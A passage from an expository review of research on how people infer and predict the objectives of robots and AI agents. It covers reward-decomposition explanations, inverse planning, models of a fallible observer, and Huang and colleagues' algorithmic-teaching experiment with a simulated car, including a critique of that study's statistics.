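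Less distorted maps led to better rankings and better paths, but distortion correlated more strongly with ranking scores than with path scores. In a grid where values fell off smoothly from one square, the correlations were −0.97 for rankings and −0.63 for paths. In a grid with random values, they were −0.83 and −0.68. A second experiment attached values to colours and had participants plan a path that collected coloured samples. Distortion again correlated significantly with rankings, but not significantly with paths. Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions.

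Sanneman and colleagues attribute the result for colours to the more complex visualisations. Participants in that task had to look up each colour's value before comparing paths, so they had more chances to make mistakes when turning the explanation into a plan. Part of the difference between rankings and paths may also come from the tests. Participants can read a ranking almost directly off a heat map, while a path can score well by luck or badly because of one square. Still, we would expect this pattern if knowing an objective and planning with it are partly separate skills.

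The participants had no time limit and no other task. A passenger on the phone or a cyclist watching three cars has less attention to spare. Sanneman also ran experiments in which people had to carry out other tasks while they received an explanation. Together with her other experiments, these suggest that giving people more complete information about a reward increases their workload.

### Showing people the rewards a robot expects

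Some explanations do part of the planning for people. A robot trained by reinforcement learning often estimates, for each action it could take, the total reward that will follow. Reward decomposition splits this estimate by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each term on the right is the expected future reward of one type after the robot takes action a in state s. A screen can show these terms as bars. For a car, one bar might represent safety and another speed, and the car takes the action whose bars have the highest total. Each bar shows how much a feature matters to this particular choice, including later consequences, while a weight shows only how much the feature matters in general.

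Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested these bars on 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They built a game in which an agent controls a tank and must attack one of four objects on each map. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to its own side. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing what it did.

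After each prediction, one group saw no explanation, one saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, and one saw both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. Because the explanations came after the predictions, participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new map.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The group with both explanations did this significantly better than the group with no explanation. People who had seen bars were also more likely to mention that the agent was trying to maximise its score. They made up 36 of the 46 who mentioned it.

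The accuracy of predictions, however, varied widely from one map to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. The bars seem to have helped most on the three maps with enemy tanks. Many participants expected the agent to protect a friendly city from the tanks, but it ignored them unless there was no other enemy to attack. This behaviour fits the agent's objective, since none of its six types of reward was for damaging tanks. A longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports that both groups with bars predicted better on all three maps than both groups without. Even so, 77% of all participants were wrong on one of these maps.

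On two other maps, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone in the group with only bars got one of these maps wrong. On three more maps, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. On one of those three, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

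People can therefore describe an agent better without predicting its behaviour any better. This is less surprising given that a participant could get full marks for a description with four general ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Someone who knows all four still can't tell which of two large forts the agent will attack when one is healthier but more dangerous. The comparisons on single maps are less certain than the overall result, because each group had only about 30 people.

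The explanations also took effort to use. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others, but those given both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Those who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. A pedestrian at a crossing could not use an explanation that takes minutes to read, although an engineer reviewing a robot's decisions might.

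The bars did reveal an effect of the agent's training that no one could have learned from the game's scoring rules alone. The agent had trained partly by trying random actions, some of which hit its own side, and its estimates still included penalties for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed that it seemed to expect penalties without reason, and all eight had seen the bars.

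#### Weights that suggest the wrong priority

The size of a reward can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a version of Pacman in which it earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for eating a ghost. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many of them, although someone who read this list of rewards would probably expect it to hunt ghosts.

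In the notation of θ·φ, the weight on normal pills was small but the total available was large. To see this, an observer has to know the maze as well as the weights and add up rewards over a whole game. Septon and colleagues themselves decided on the correct answers by watching each agent's actions and estimates over several full games, rather than by working out its priorities from the weights.

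They then asked people to name the priorities of several agents, with 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both games. This is limited evidence that people can predict behaviour, because participants only had to say which of two rewards an agent put first, and the bars nearly displayed the answer. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well.

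People still found close cases difficult. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw bars for the agent's most important decisions identified the right order 55% of the time, and those who saw bars for randomly chosen decisions did so 44% of the time. Without bars, participants were right 26% of the time when shown the important decisions and 18% when shown random ones. They could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so random guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

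#### Instructions as a substitute for an objective

An AI chatbot's written instructions are often the nearest thing it has to a stated objective. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people predicted a chatbot's average choices in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They first made their own choices in nine such problems, then saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received. These told it to be a helpful assistant that strictly follows the user's instructions, and stated that the user might earn tokens worth a tenth of a cent each.

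Participants saw everything the chatbot had been told, but the instructions don't mention how it would weigh a safe payment against a risky one, so participants had to guess. Someone who guessed the chatbot's preferences wrong could make a wrong prediction even if they reasoned perfectly from that guess. The design is therefore a better test of whether instructions reveal an objective than of whether people can work out behaviour from an objective they know.

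### Why planning from known weights is hard

Scoring one plan is easy enough for anyone who passed Sukkerd and colleagues' screening. Suppose that in the delivery task each second costs $1, each expected collision $50 and each private area crossed $20. If the robot proposes a route that takes 90 seconds, with 0.2 expected collisions and one private area, the route costs $90 + $10 + $20 = $120.

Now suppose the robot could also go around by a public corridor at half speed, taking 115 seconds with no collisions and no private areas. That costs $115, so the proposed route is not the best. Calculating this cost is no harder than the first calculation, but participants will do it only if they think of driving slowly along the corridor.

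The number of possible routes grows very quickly with the size of the grid. A grid of 5 by 5 squares has 8,512 routes between opposite corners that never visit a square twice, and a grid of 6 by 6 has 1,262,816. If the robot's only objective were to minimise distance, a person could ignore nearly all of them. But where some squares carry a reward, as in Sanneman and colleagues' grids, the reward on a longer route can outweigh the extra distance, so a person can't rule that route out without looking at what lies along it. Planning software often handles this by reusing its results for stretches that many routes share, which is hard to do by eye.

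Options are harder to rule out when each is better on some features. If one route is faster, safer and less intrusive than another, it is the better choice whatever the weights are. The easy check question in Sukkerd and colleagues' study relied on a case like this, or on a proposed route that was very bad. Neither the office route nor the corridor is better on every feature, so the answer depends on the exact figures. If crossing a private area cost $10 instead of $20, the office route would cost $110 and become the better choice.

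Over a long horizon, a choice can have consequences that are not visible when it is made. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the tank carried its remaining health over to the next map, so the best target on one map depended partly on maps that nobody had seen yet. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that users struggle to evaluate the long-term consequences of each action and how different concerns interact.

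People can avoid some of this work when they need only a rough prediction. A passenger who wants to know whether the car will merge ahead or behind doesn't need its exact path. Strictly, though, they still have to compare the best way of merging ahead with the best way of merging behind, and finding each is a separate planning problem. Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice test removed most of that work by supplying four finished trajectories. On the road, a passenger who expects a defensive car to brake is probably relying on what they have seen defensive drivers do rather than calculating anything.

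## How people infer an objective from behaviour

Few passengers ever see the weights in a car's objective, so any idea they have of it probably comes from watching the car drive. When a computer infers an objective from behaviour, roboticists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The computer looks for objectives that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Huang and colleagues assume that people do something similar. As evidence they cite two works of psychology, one about dots moving through mazes and the other mostly about young children.

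### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people explain what an agent does by planning in reverse. People assume that an agent takes a fairly efficient route to its goal, so they look for the goal that would make the observed route efficient. In symbols,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before the agent moved. P(actions | goal) is how probable the observed actions would be for an agent with that goal, given the walls in its way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1.

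In the first of three experiments, 16 participants watched a dot move through a grid containing a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each was to be the dot's destination. In some animations the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, but the dot went around the wall instead. A little later, the dot's most recent steps fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the dot had not taken the shortcut.

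Someone who looked only at the dot's latest step could not have made this distinction. Baker and colleagues tested a simple rule that uses only that step against inverse planning. Over all 99 animations, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' average ratings, against 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model, which allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. The figures are close because the rule and the model usually give the same answer. They differ on the animations with a gap in the wall, where the rule failed. The difference in correlation was slightly larger in a second experiment (0.91 against 0.95), where participants saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point.

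The third experiment most resembles predicting a robot's behaviour in a new situation. Its 23 participants watched up to four complete paths by the same agent to a visible goal. They then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point: a direct one or one that passed through a particular spot. When the earlier paths had bent only to get around a wall, participants did not conclude that the agent wanted to visit that spot. When the agent had gone out of its way for no visible reason, they expected it to do so again, and they were more confident if the detour was large or they had seen it several times.

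To predict new actions, the model averages over the goals that the agent might have:

P(new actions | actions) = Σ P(new actions | goal) × P(goal | actions)

where Σ means adding up over all the goals. A version that allowed for one stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' ratings. A version that allowed only a final goal had a correlation of −0.03.

This is good evidence that people can carry an inferred goal over to a new starting point. It is weaker evidence that their predictions are accurate, because Baker and colleagues compared them with a model's predictions and not with what an agent went on to do. The walls and the goal also stayed in the same place. This kind of model can handle bigger changes. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), used such a model to predict how an agent would act when the constraints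 of its environment changed.

The instructions also described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species, so participants did not have to decide whether the dot had a goal at all. A pedestrian watching an unfamiliar machine may have to make that decision.

### Weighing rewards against costs

A goal in these mazes is a place, whereas a car's objective is a set of trade-offs. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, describe how people might infer trade-offs too. They propose that even young children expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, where

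U(plan) = total reward − total cost

and the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(U/κ). As with the Boltzmann-rational policy, the agent sometimes picks a worse plan, and does so more often if κ is large. An observer who sees a choice can then use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs that probably led to it.

In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said the puppet preferred crackers. They couldn't have inferred this by counting its choices, because it had chosen each treat once. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked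 the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

In a task for adults that resembles the delivery robot example, an agent crosses two kinds of terrain to reach a target and can pick up either of two packages on the way. An observer can infer from the agent's path which terrain is harder to cross and which package is worth more.

This account also explains why some behaviour reveals more than other behaviour. Someone who climbs to a top shelf for an orange must want it a good deal, but taking one within reach could mean anything from mild interest to a craving. Turning down an orange, however, is more informative when it is within reach than when it is on the top shelf. As Huang and colleagues point out, a car on an empty motorway drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger therefore cannot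 learn from this how the car will merge, however long they watch.

Observers still need sensible starting assumptions, because many combinations of rewards and costs can produce the same behaviour. A person on a long walk may be making an effort to get somewhere or may enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and that they also draw on knowledge of what most people like. They warn that people may make mistakes by assuming that others' costs are like their own. Such mistakes seem more likely with machines. For example, a delivery robot may go around mud when its objective penalises only the risk of getting stuck. Someone who sees this may think the robot is keeping clean and expect it to avoid puddles as well.

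The theory covers how people interpret deliberate actions, not habits or reflexes. It describes what people expect of others, so it can be right even if nobody maximises utility.

### Three ways to model the observer

For a robot with weights θ that has shown a trajectory ξ, the rule becomes

P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) × P(θ)

P(ξ | θ) is how probable a person would find the trajectory ξ if the robot had the weights θ. If the observer sees several demonstrations, P(ξ | θ) is the product of the probabilities for each one. Huang and colleagues use this rule throughout, and their models of the observer differ only in P(ξ | θ).

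Under exact inference, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if the trajectory ξ is a best one for the weights θ, and 0 otherwise. One demonstration can therefore rule out a set of weights permanently. This kind of inference is hard for people because they have to judge whether the trajectory is a best one for every set of weights under consideration. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants often failed to recognise whether a route was the best one at a single set of prices.

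The other models allow for mistakes by the observer. They use a distance d between the robot's trajectory and the best trajectory under θ.

- With a tolerance τ, the observer rules out θ only if d is greater than τ.
- With gradual reweighting, P(ξ | θ) is proportional to exp(−λd). The observer never rules anything out completely, but trusts θ less as d grows. A larger λ makes the observer stricter.

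#### The delivery robot again

Suppose an observer knows that a robot loses 1 point for each step and thinks it loses 1, 3 or 5 points for a mud square, all equally likely. The robot first takes a two-step detour around one mud square. Later it drives through the mud rather than take a four-step detour.

If the penalty for mud were 1, the robot should have driven through it the first time. If the penalty were 5, it should have gone around the second time. Only a penalty of 3 makes both choices optimal, so exact inference leaves 3 as the only possibility.

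Let d be the difference in score between the best available route and the route the robot took. If the penalty for mud is 1, d is 1 for the first route, because the robot lost 2 points when it could have lost 1. It is 0 for the second route, which was the best available, so the total is 1. If the penalty is 5, the total is also 1, because of the second route. If the penalty is 3, the total is 0. With λ = 1, penalties of 1, 3 and 5 get weights of e⁻¹, 1 and e⁻¹, or about 0.37, 1 and 0.37. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives the penalty of 3 a probability of about 0.58.

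| Observer | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstrations | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exact inference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 0.5 points | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 1 point | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reweighting, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Reweighting, λ = 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

An observer can thus identify the objective from the same two deliveries or learn nothing from them, depending on how finely the observer can tell good routes from slightly worse ones. The models also differ in the effect of repetition. An exact observer learns nothing from seeing the two deliveries again, while an observer with λ = 1 who sees both of them three times gives the cost of 3 a probability of 0.91. That probability is probably higher than people would give after watching the same thing three times.

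Exact inference can also leave an observer with no explanation at all. An observer who had considered only 1 and 5 would have to rule out both. With reweighting, they would still think 1 and 5 equally likely and could act on that, but they would never arrive at 3, however many more deliveries they saw.

Huang and colleagues chose τ and λ by trying powers of ten and keeping the values for which the simulated observer gained from seeing several different examples. This is reasonable for choosing what to show people, but they did not estimate the values from people's answers, so the values don't establish how tolerant people are.

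#### Three kinds of distance

The example measured distance by reward, which suits an observer who has trouble telling apart two routes with similar scores. Huang and colleagues also considered people who have trouble telling apart routes that look alike. For them, d is the average physical distance between the two trajectories:

d = (1/T) Σ ‖position on one trajectory at time t − position on the other at time t‖

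where T is the number of time steps and the sum runs over all of them. (The full version compares the robot's whole state, such as its speed and heading, as well as its position.)

These two distances can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an observer thinks mud carries a penalty of 5. They expect the robot to go the long way around on its second delivery, but see it drive straight through. The two routes differ by only 1 point of reward, which is weak evidence against a penalty of 5, but they may be several metres apart, which gives an observer who compares physical paths good reason to change their mind.

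The third option is distance by strategy, where d is zero if both trajectories use the same strategy and infinite if they don't. A tolerance and reweighting therefore give the same result. In the example, this observer would rule out 1 and 5, because going around and driving through are different strategies, but would learn nothing from how much room a car leaves when it merges behind another one. In Huang and colleagues' user study, a tolerance combined with physical distance gave the best results.

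Reweighting by reward is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method for inferring objectives from imperfect demonstrations. In that method, P(ξ | θ) is proportional to exp(λθ·φ(ξ)). Since d is the best possible score under θ minus the score of ξ, exp(−λd) is the same expression divided by a number that doesn't depend on ξ. But maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes and the observer allows for them, while Huang and colleagues assume a perfect robot and a fallible observer.

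Strictly, the equivalence requires scaling the probabilities under each θ so that they add up to 1 across all possible trajectories. If the two routes are the only options in each delivery, this lowers the probability of the correct mud cost from 0.58 to 0.51. Huang and colleagues left this step out of their experiments after finding that it made little difference.

### What a demonstration leaves possible

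Real weights can take any value, so two deliveries normally can't determine them exactly. Lee and colleagues define the behaviour equivalence class of a demonstration as the set of weights under which that demonstration would still be optimal. An exact observer who sees the demonstration can narrow the weights down to this set, but no further.

Each route the robot could have taken but didn't gives a condition on the weights:

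w·(φ(route taken) − φ(other route)) ≥ 0

where w is Lee and colleagues' symbol for the weights. The two-step detour shows that mud costs at least as much as two steps, and the refused four-step detour shows that it costs no more than four. Together they leave every value from 2 to 4, which is precise enough for a single mud square but not for wider patches.

Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is by how much it shrinks this set. With only two features and weight vectors of fixed length, every possible objective is a point on a circle. Taking into account that the robot wasted no steps, the first delivery narrows the possible objectives to about 7% of the circle, and the two deliveries together narrow them to about 3.5%.

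An observer can work out these conditions only by thinking of the other routes. For each point on the robot's route, standard IRL generates an alternative by changing the action there and then continuing in the best way. Lee and colleagues doubt that people do this. People tend to consider only a few alternatives, usually ones that make sense as a whole. For the second delivery, one of the alternatives from standard IRL first avoids mud and then drives through it, which no set of weights in that task would make the best choice.

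The alternatives people think of depend on what they already believe. Someone who has concluded from the first delivery that the robot's objective penalises mud heavily will expect it to take the long detour on the second. When it drives straight through the mud, they will be surprised and lower their estimate of the penalty. Someone who never thinks of the detour will just see a robot driving straight to its destination, and won't learn from the same demonstration that the penalty has an upper limit.

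### Robots that are still learning

All these models assume that the robot acts as well as its objective allows, but a robot in training often doesn't. If it drives through mud because it hasn't yet found the way around, an observer who assumes it is optimal will conclude that its objective penalises mud only slightly.

People can allow for an agent's ignorance when they infer what it wants from its choices. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe four-year-olds who watched two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit, after which one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly picked that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruit. They treated the bad choice as a sign of ignorance rather than odd taste.

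Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied how adults interpret the behaviour of robots in training. They first interviewed nine people who watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling in. From 264 statements, they identified four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. They then showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned up dirt without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table.

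The observers distinguished the robots' goals from their knowledge. Early on, they often wrote that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings. By the last videos, these comments had almost disappeared. Their ratings of how much the robots had learned also rose in line with the robots' actual progress. Observers who make this distinction wouldn't necessarily take a robot's early mistakes as evidence of its priorities.

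People were less reliable about what the robots were trying to achieve. One person in the interviews thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward had no term for safety. In the second study, Hilpert and colleagues explained the rewards beforehand, and people still added aims of their own. Some thought the robot arm was trying to place the medication safely for the patient, although it was rewarded only for moving the box towards the target and getting it there. Someone with this belief might expect the arm to slow down near a glass of water.

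The study did not ask people to predict anything, so it can't show whether such beliefs lead to wrong predictions. The wording of its questions may also have encouraged some of the answers. The question "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?" is hard to answer without attributing a goal to the robot, although a few people said that it had none.

### Extrapolating without an objective

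People could also predict a robot's behaviour without inferring its objective. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn the robot's policy directly, by connecting situations to actions, or may first decide which strategy the robot will use and then fill in the details.

#### Copying

An observer who learns the policy directly expects the robot to do what it did in the most similar situation. This often gives the same prediction as inferring the objective, so a test must use a situation where the two predictions differ. Suppose the delivery robot, after its two deliveries, comes to three mud squares in a row, with a detour of eight extra steps. An observer who has learned that the robot takes short detours and refuses long ones will expect it to drive through. The observer from the table with λ = 1 will assign a probability of 0.79 to the detour, because going around is better if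 mud costs 3 or 5. The robot goes around, since the true cost is 3.

Some experiments of this kind have been done, and they count against simple copying. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe studies in which infants repeatedly watched one agent hop over a barrier to reach another. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the agent still hopped than if it went straight across. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, and an infant who expected the same movement again should have been more surprised by the straight path. The participants in Baker and colleagues' third experiment reasoned similarly when they disregarded a bend that a wall explained. But both tasks involved a single obvious goal, and copying may be more tempting when the behaviour depends on several features that an observer can't easily weigh.

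#### Attributing a routine

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light before crossing the road. An observer who knows this script can predict what a person will do at a crossing without knowing where they are going or why.

They built a system, ROTE, that works this way. It has a large language model write short programs that could have produced the behaviour so far. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight each program, much as the models above do, and combines the programs' predictions. The programs can contain goals but don't have to.

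The test used a small grid world with coloured blocks, where agents followed one of ten routines. Some routines were repetitive, such as moving up to a wall and then down again. Others had a goal, such as bringing blue blocks together. Ten people also acted out the routines. Other participants watched part of a trajectory and predicted the next five actions, and 25 of them did this for the human players. The predictors had an advantage over ROTE because they had first seen three other trajectories by the same player or program.

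ROTE predicted the human players' next actions about as well as people did, and was not significantly worse than people at predicting the programmed agents. People were better than ROTE when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better on some repetitive patterns. This suggests that, compared with ROTE, people look for goals more readily than for routines, although they were also better at predicting one routine, a clockwise patrol.

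Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with an inverse-planning program. Over several steps, ROTE correctly predicted 33% of the human players' actions, while the inverse-planning program predicted 16%, about the rate expected from guessing among six options. The inverse-planning program relied on fairly small language models, so its failure is little evidence about whether inverse planning describes people well. ROTE's success isn't proof that people think in scripts either. Jha and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether the programs match the way people reason.

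Routines can carry over to new environments. For example, an agent can follow the wall clockwise wherever there are walls. Given 20 steps of an agent's behaviour in one grid, ROTE predicted its next ten actions in a different grid better than the other programs tested, although less well than in the original grid. Jha and colleagues did not test people on prediction in a new grid.

Two of the ten agents show when a routine and an objective predict different behaviour. One follows the outer wall clockwise. The other plans routes from corner to corner, with a penalty for touching coloured blocks. If there are no blocks along the edge, they look much alike, and an observer could predict either of them by assuming it follows a patrol routine. If a block is in the way, the first agent carries on along the wall and the second leaves the edge to avoid it. An observer who had seen only clear edges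 would have no evidence about which kind of agent it was, whether the observer thought in terms of routines or objectives.

#### Choosing a strategy first

Huang and colleagues' other suggestion is that a passenger first predicts whether the car will merge ahead or behind, and only then pictures the manoeuvre. To make that prediction, the passenger needs to have seen the car use each strategy.

Exact inference can require far fewer examples than inference that starts by choosing a strategy. In Huang and colleagues' simulated driving task, a single well-chosen example let an exact observer rule out every set of weights except the right one, because each wrong set would have produced an at least slightly different best trajectory in that scene. That observer could then predict merging both ahead and behind without having seen both. A passenger who chooses the strategy first, and has only seen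 the car merge behind, may never expect it to merge ahead.

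## Whether observers must see every strategy a robot can use

Huang and colleagues noticed a pattern only after running their driving experiment, and it led them to suspect that people choose a strategy first. In each situation, the car could use one of two strategies, such as merging ahead of another car or merging behind it. Participants who had seen only one of the two did worse at predicting the other than participants who had seen neither. If people were only learning the car's objective, an extra example should have helped them, or at worst made no difference.

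### The simulated highway

Every environment in the experiment has three lanes and one other car. The automated car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and must either merge into the right lane or continue forward. The environments differ in this goal (2 options) and in the other car's starting distance (16), lane (3), starting speed (13) and later changes of speed (17), for a total of 21,216 combinations.

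Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, divides them as follows.

| Situation | Environments | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: the other car is in the right lane, where the automated car has to go | 3,536 | speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking: the other car is in front, in the same lane | 1,768 | stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
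| Tailgating: the other car is behind, in the same lane | 1,768 | speed up, or change lanes |
| Other: the automated car reaches its goal without interacting with the other car | 14,144 | merge, or drive forward |

So the other car makes no difference in two thirds of the environments. A passenger who watched eight randomly chosen scenes would see fewer than three interactions on average and have about an even chance of seeing no braking scene.

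All participants watched a car with the same objective. Its weights were −64 for closeness to the other car, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for departure from the initial speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from the goal. The last four features run from 0 to 1, so their weights are comparable. For example, the largest departure from the initial speed is penalised ten times as heavily as the most turning. Closeness is on a different scale, so the −64 doesn't mean that the car keeps far away from others. Huang and colleagues describe this objective as not overly cautious about staying away from other cars, which few people would guess from the weights.

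### How the program chose examples

Huang and colleagues chose what to show people by algorithmic teaching. In this method, a computer picks the examples that should teach a learner fastest, according to a model of how the learner learns. Their program started with 1,000 candidate sets of weights, all equally likely, and then repeated three steps:

1. For every environment, find the trajectory that the car would take.
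2. Calculate how probable the true weights would seem to the modelled learner after seeing that trajectory as well as the examples already chosen.
3. Add the environment that makes this probability highest.

It stopped when no further example raised the probability, or after ten examples.

This procedure is called greedy because it picks the best next example without planning further ahead. Suppose the learner either rules out a candidate or keeps it. Of 1,000 candidates, scene A would rule out 600. Scene B would rule out 500, but A also rules out 450 of those. Scene C would rule out only 300, but A also rules out just 50 of those. The program picks A first, which leaves 400 candidates. It then picks C, which rules out another 250, over B, which rules out more on its own but would now rule out only 50. This leaves 150 candidates, so the true weights now have a probability of 1 in 150.

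Greedy selection can miss the best set of examples, but for a learner of this kind the loss is limited. Showing a scene later in the sequence never rules out more new candidates than showing it earlier would have. A standard theorem therefore guarantees that the greedily chosen set rules out at least 63% as many candidates as the best set of the same size.

The choice of examples depended heavily on the assumed learner. An exact learner needed only one example. The program chose more, up to eight, for the approximate learners, which combine one of the three distances with either a tolerance or gradual reweighting.

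Huang and colleagues first tried the examples on simulated learners. Each learned best from the examples chosen for it. Examples chosen for learners who compare positions also worked fairly well for the others. An exact learner learned everything from eight random scenes, while the other simulated learners learned very little from them.

These results depend on the program assuming roughly the right tolerance for the learner. When Huang made the simulated learners twice as tolerant as the program assumed, they gave the true weights a probability close to zero whichever examples they saw.

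### What people learned from the examples

Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups. One group saw the single example for an exact learner, and the others saw examples for the five kinds of approximate learner. At the end, participants had to name the car's two possible goals. The researchers excluded the 30 who got this wrong, leaving 161.

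Each participant took six of the multiple-choice tests described earlier, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating situations. The score on each test was again the participant's confidence, made negative if the answer was wrong.

If a person always reports confidence c and gets a share p of the tests right, their average score is c(2p − 1). Someone who guesses is right a quarter of the time and averages −c/2. Someone who always knows which strategy the car will use, but has to guess between the two options that use it, averages zero. A group that averages zero may therefore have learned a good deal.

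The best approximate model combined a tolerance with physical distance. Participants who saw its examples did significantly better than those who saw the exact learner's single example (p = .025). If the two sets of examples were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than exact inference.

This comparison is biased in favor of the winning model, because Huang and colleagues chose which model to include after seeing how all five had done. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons they could have made. Here it gives .125, which is no longer significant at the usual .05 level.

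Even the differences among the approximate models were uncertain. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, gave F(2,163) = 2.69 and p = .07 for the kind of distance. The figure of 163 is surprisingly high, since only 161 people remained and this comparison leaves out the exact-inference group. The group for distance by strategy may have been counted twice, because ruling candidates out and reweighting them are the same for that distance.

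The winning group had also seen more examples than the exact-inference group. Huang and colleagues checked whether this explained the result and found a correlation of 0.03 between the number of examples in each group and its performance, so simply showing more examples does not seem to help.

#### Comparison with random scenes

Passengers in a car see whatever scenes come up. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues recruited 33 more people, kept 28 of them, and showed them eight random scenes. Participants taught with the best approximate model scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). Those who saw the exact learner's single example seemed to do worse than the random group.

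With about 27 people in each group, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least three quarters of a standard deviation. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit from algorithmic teaching. Still, the simulated approximate learners had learned very little from random scenes, so if they resembled people closely, the difference between the groups should have been large. The participants apparently learned something from the random scenes that the simulated learners did not.

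The random group also saw only one sequence of scenes. To avoid an unusually good or bad one, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact learner, and used the median one. But in their simulations, an exact learner could identify the true weights from the random sequence, so many of the 1,000 were probably tied for the best score. The ranking would then have been little help in finding a sequence that was typical for people.

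### The harm of one-sided examples

Huang and colleagues found that participants tended to do well on a test if they had seen the strategy it required. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they tended to think that the car would always use that one.

Huang and colleagues turned this pattern into a count of "helpful" examples. If a participant has seen x examples of the strategy used in the test and y examples of its opposite, the count is x when x is greater than zero and −y otherwise.

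| Examples seen | Count for a test of merging ahead | Count for a test of merging behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of merging behind | −2 | 2 |
| 1 of merging ahead, 3 of merging behind | 1 | 3 |

The correlation between this count and average performance was very strong, at 0.83 (p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹), but the p-value exaggerates the evidence. It is consistent with about 42 data points, which is what six tests in each of seven groups would give. These points are not independent, because the same people supplied all six points for their group. Some of the counts are also linked by definition, as the second row of the table shows.

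More importantly, Huang and colleagues devised the count after seeing the pattern it describes. Researchers can usually find a formula that fits well if they choose it after seeing the data. The real test would be to use the count to predict the scores of new participants who had seen different examples.

The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether the one-sided examples made people wrong more often or more confident in their wrong answers. Suppose people who have seen neither merge guess with a confidence of 2. They are right a quarter of the time, so they average −1. People who have seen the car merge only behind might choose that strategy with a confidence of 5 in a test where the car merges ahead. They are always wrong, so they average −5. If their confidence had also been 2, they would have averaged −2. In this example, additional wrong answers account for one point of the four-point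 drop, and higher confidence accounts for the other three.

Both kinds of harm matter to a passenger. Someone who is confidently wrong will be more surprised, and less likely to watch for the other manoeuvre, than someone who knows they are guessing. But the two harms call for different remedies, since a warning that the car sometimes does something else might fix overconfidence without another example. Huang and colleagues say the accuracy results were analogous when they compared the approximate models, but neither their paper nor Huang's dissertation gives percentages.

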